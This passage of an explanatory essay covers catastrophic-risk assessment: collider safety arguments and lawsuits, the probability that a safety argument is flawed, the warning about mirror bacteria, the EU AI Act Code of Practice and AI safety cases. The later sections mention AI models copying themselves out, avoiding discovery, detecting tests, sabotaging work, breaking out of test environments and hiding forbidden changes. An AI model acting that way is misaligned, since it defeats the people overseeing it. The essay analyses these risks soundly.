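The comparison with cosmic rays has a weakness, because a cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so whatever it creates keeps moving at high speed. Two beams that meet head-on can create something almost at rest, which might stay in the Earth. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually fall into stars and make them explode. Because astronomers see few exploding stars, the paper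 could put an upper limit of about 1 in 50 million on the danger from RHIC.

The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) that this limit was not reassuring. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means

6,000,000,000 / 50,000,000 = 120

expected deaths, and nobody would approve a physics experiment that was going to kill 120 people. An upper limit is not an estimate, and the true danger could be far smaller. But Kent was right that the laboratory's defenders had not asked how small the probability needed to be before they declared it small enough.

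The same worries returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. CERN, which runs it, published a new safety review in 2008 by five physicists, most of them on its own staff. They calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. Most physicists also expect any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody has observed this. So Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that black holes do not evaporate and looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If the LHC could make black holes that would destroy the Earth soon enough to matter to anyone, cosmic rays would have made them in these stars too, and the many old ones that astronomers can see would no longer exist.

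Evidence from distant stars also avoids a problem with citing the Earth's survival. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, any observer would find their own planet intact, because nobody would be left on the destroyed ones. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?*, got around this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If planets rarely lasted long, observers should expect to live on one that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

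The courts decided the collider cases without trying to judge the physics. Walter Wagner, who had worked in radiation safety, failed to stop the RHIC collider. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, partly because American agencies had helped fund it without publishing an impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid too small a share for the collider to count as a major federal action. In 2010 an appeals court agreed that the case could not proceed, because Wagner had shown only a speculative fear, not a credible threat of harm, and because the lack of an impact statement would not cause the destruction of the Earth.

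In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a German citizen who wanted the government to act against the Large Hadron Collider. The court held that high stakes could lower the standard of proof, but that anyone warning of a disaster, even the end of the Earth, must still explain how the experiment could cause it. Otherwise, the judges said, anyone could block any research by inventing a suitable warning.

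RHIC began collisions in 2000 and the LHC in 2009, and neither has harmed the Earth. This is weak evidence about the original risk, because people would have seen the same result whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 50 million or 1 in 50.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) raised a more general objection in *Probing the Improbable*. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's reasoning is sound. Readers want to know the probability of the disaster, and the reasoning might contain a mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

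P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that one such report in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The probability of disaster is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

or about 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Further work on the calculation would barely change the total, even if it reduced the report's own figure to zero.

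Serious flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues point to retracted papers and famous miscalculations. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because one kind of lithium in the bomb reacted when they had assumed it would not.

The formula doesn't show that colliders are dangerous, because a collider can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. The result depends on the risk of disaster if the argument fails. If that risk is 1 in a trillion, the possibility of a flaw adds practically nothing to the safety report's estimate of 1 in a billion. But somebody has to justify the figure of 1 in a trillion, and they can't use the safety report to do it, because the figure applies only if the report is wrong.

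The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't rely on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed in one case in a million. In the example, the flaws would then add 1 in 10 billion to the risk. The LHC's defenders argued both from the theory that black holes evaporate and from the survival of old stars. These arguments share some basic physics, so they aren't fully independent, but a mistake in one would not necessarily invalidate the other.

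The formula applies to warnings as well. Suppose someone has an argument that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, with a probability of 99 percent if the argument is sound. A listener who sees a 40 percent chance of a flaw, and would otherwise put the risk at 5 percent, should say

0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.61

or 61 percent. Confidence in a conclusion can't sensibly be much higher than confidence in the reasoning, unless there are other reasons to believe it.

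### Mirror bacteria

Outsiders raised the collider scenarios before physicists examined them, but the warning about mirror life came from scientists who might have created it. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. No one has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade.

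In December 2024, 38 scientists published the warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* (Adamala et al., 2024). One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article and covered whether anyone could build mirror bacteria and what would follow, so readers who doubted a step in the argument could look up the evidence for it.

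The scenario has four main steps. Someone builds a mirror bacterium, it escapes or someone releases it, it finds enough food, and it infects people, animals and plants whose defences fail to stop it. The defences might fail because immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and enzymes that cut up ordinary proteins work badly on mirror ones. The viruses that limit ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror cell. The bacterium could feed on substances that have no handedness, such as glycerol, and a mirror version of a bacterium that lives on sunlight would need even less food.

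All this evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments on mirror molecules, from ordinary bacteria on unusual diets, and from people born with defective immune systems who get severe infections. A direct test would require building the organism, which the scientists want to prevent. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers." They met a burden of proof themselves, by supporting each step of their argument, before placing one on anyone who wants to go ahead.

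Some objections are biological. A mirror bacterium might grow too slowly to compete, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Parts of the immune system don't depend on handedness and might still work against it. The technical report treats both points as reasons for uncertainty. They make a global disaster less likely, but a bacterium that spread slowly and that no animal could fight off would still be very bad.

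Other critics worry more about the research that a ban would stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image enzymes, has defended this work and thinks a living mirror cell is a long way off. Adamala and colleagues also want research on mirror molecules to continue, so the dispute is about where it should stop. At a meeting in Manchester in September 2025, scientists disagreed about mirror ribosomes, which a mirror cell would use to make its proteins. A mirror ribosome would help chemists make drugs, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to building a mirror cell.

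Scientists have agreed more easily about the cell itself. In February 2025, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, many participants signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. The resulting promises and recommendations don't bind a laboratory that disagrees.

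The scientists who warned about mirror cells were asking people to give up little, an advantage that people who warn about AI lack. Nobody can yet build a mirror cell, no company earns money from one, and chemists can make many of the useful molecules without one. In the formula for the man on the ladder, the benefit of climbing is small. The same evidence might not have persuaded anyone to close an industry.

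### What the EU asks of AI developers

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how companies can fulfil these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

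That chapter requires a company to write scenarios, in suitable number and detail, of how its AI model could cause each harm it identifies as a risk. The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. It then uses the scenarios to model each risk, tests what the AI model can do, and estimates, in numbers or in words, how probable and how severe the harm would be.

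Next the company compares the result with the criteria for acceptable risk that it defined beforehand, leaving a safety margin for errors. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why and describing the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold.

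The Code already lists loss of control, so a company must write a scenario about it even if nobody has proved that it is plausible. In this respect the Code resembles the American rule of 1978. But it avoids endless worst-case analysis, because a company must estimate the probability of what it describes and can stop when more detail would not change the decision.

Scenarios are useful here because they give testers something to check. For example, a scenario about loss of control might require a model to copy itself to an outside computer, pay for its own electricity and avoid discovery. The company can test each of these abilities, and if the model clearly lacks one, it can't yet carry out that scenario. Scenarios that nobody wrote down stay untested, so the choice of scenarios matters as much as the tests. A company that wanted an easy result could choose scenarios that require abilities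 its model clearly lacks.

The standard of proof is the weakest part, because each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. Two companies could do equally careful work and accept very different levels of risk. OpenAI's proposed limits have the same problem, but under the AI Act an outside body can object. The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

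### Safety cases

The explanation the Code requires is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made oil companies write safety cases for their offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Nuclear plants and railways use them too. The operator has to convince a regulator, who can refuse permission to run the system.

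*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make for a system's safety. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it were able to do harm, or that other AI systems, which people have reason to trust, judge it to be safe. The first argument is the easiest to support, but it applies to fewer systems as AI improves. If a model can find thousands of security flaws, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to attack computers, and has to rely on safeguards or good behaviour instead.

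AI companies have begun to write documents of this kind. Google DeepMind's safety framework requires a safety case before the release of a model that reaches certain dangerous levels of ability. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work in ways that could later lead to a catastrophe, and judged that risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the argument. These practices do not yet resemble the offshore system, in which a regulator must accept the safety case before a platform can operate.

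Safety cases have also failed in older industries. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The people who wrote its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that they had begun by assuming the aircraft was safe. People who argue for safety and people who write disaster stories both tend to find reasons for the conclusion they set out to support.

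The formula from the collider debate shows how much this can matter. Suppose a safety case for an AI system puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million. If there is a 5 percent chance that the case is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000. Collider physicists could draw on well-tested theories and on stars billions of years old. AI developers have much younger methods, and some models can tell when they are being tested, so 5 percent may be generous.

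### Which scenarios needed evidence

Some of these rules, reviews and court cases required a mechanism supported by evidence, but others did not.

| Case | Who had to show what | What a scenario needed to count |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule, 1978 | The agency had to describe the worst case | Only a gap in important information |
| Its replacement, 1986 | The agency had to evaluate possible catastrophes | Credible scientific evidence |
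| *Pfizer*, 2002 | The authorities had to show a risk | Scientific support short of proof |
| Collider safety reviews | The laboratories had to show that the machines were safe | A coherent story |
| Collider lawsuits | The people who sued had to show a threat | A credible account of how the harm would happen |
| Mirror life, 2024 | The people who warned, then anyone who wants to build it | Indirect evidence for each step |
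| EU Code, 2025 | The developer had to show that the risk is acceptable | A place on the list, or identification by the developer |

The evidence required has depended mainly on whether a scenario was used to make people examine their own project or to stop someone else's. The 1978 rule, the collider reviews and the EU Code covered scenarios without any evidence that they were likely. Judges expected more evidence from the ministers who banned virginiamycin and the people who sued to stop the LHC. The 1986 rule is an exception, since it required credible science although the agency only had to write a document. The Code is the opposite exception, because a developer that can't justify its own model may not release it, even if no outsider has shown that the model is dangerous.

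A scenario in which AI takes control from humanity would easily qualify for inclusion in a safety review, but it is less clear whether it could support a ban under the *Pfizer* standard. In that case, the last step was the best understood, because doctors knew what happens to patients when antibiotics fail, and the doubt was about the middle steps. With AI, the evidence is strongest for the early steps. Models have broken out of test environments and hidden forbidden changes, but nobody has comparable evidence that a more capable model could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. A judge who wanted some evidence for every step might allow strict limits on what companies release and still find the case for a permanent ban incomplete.
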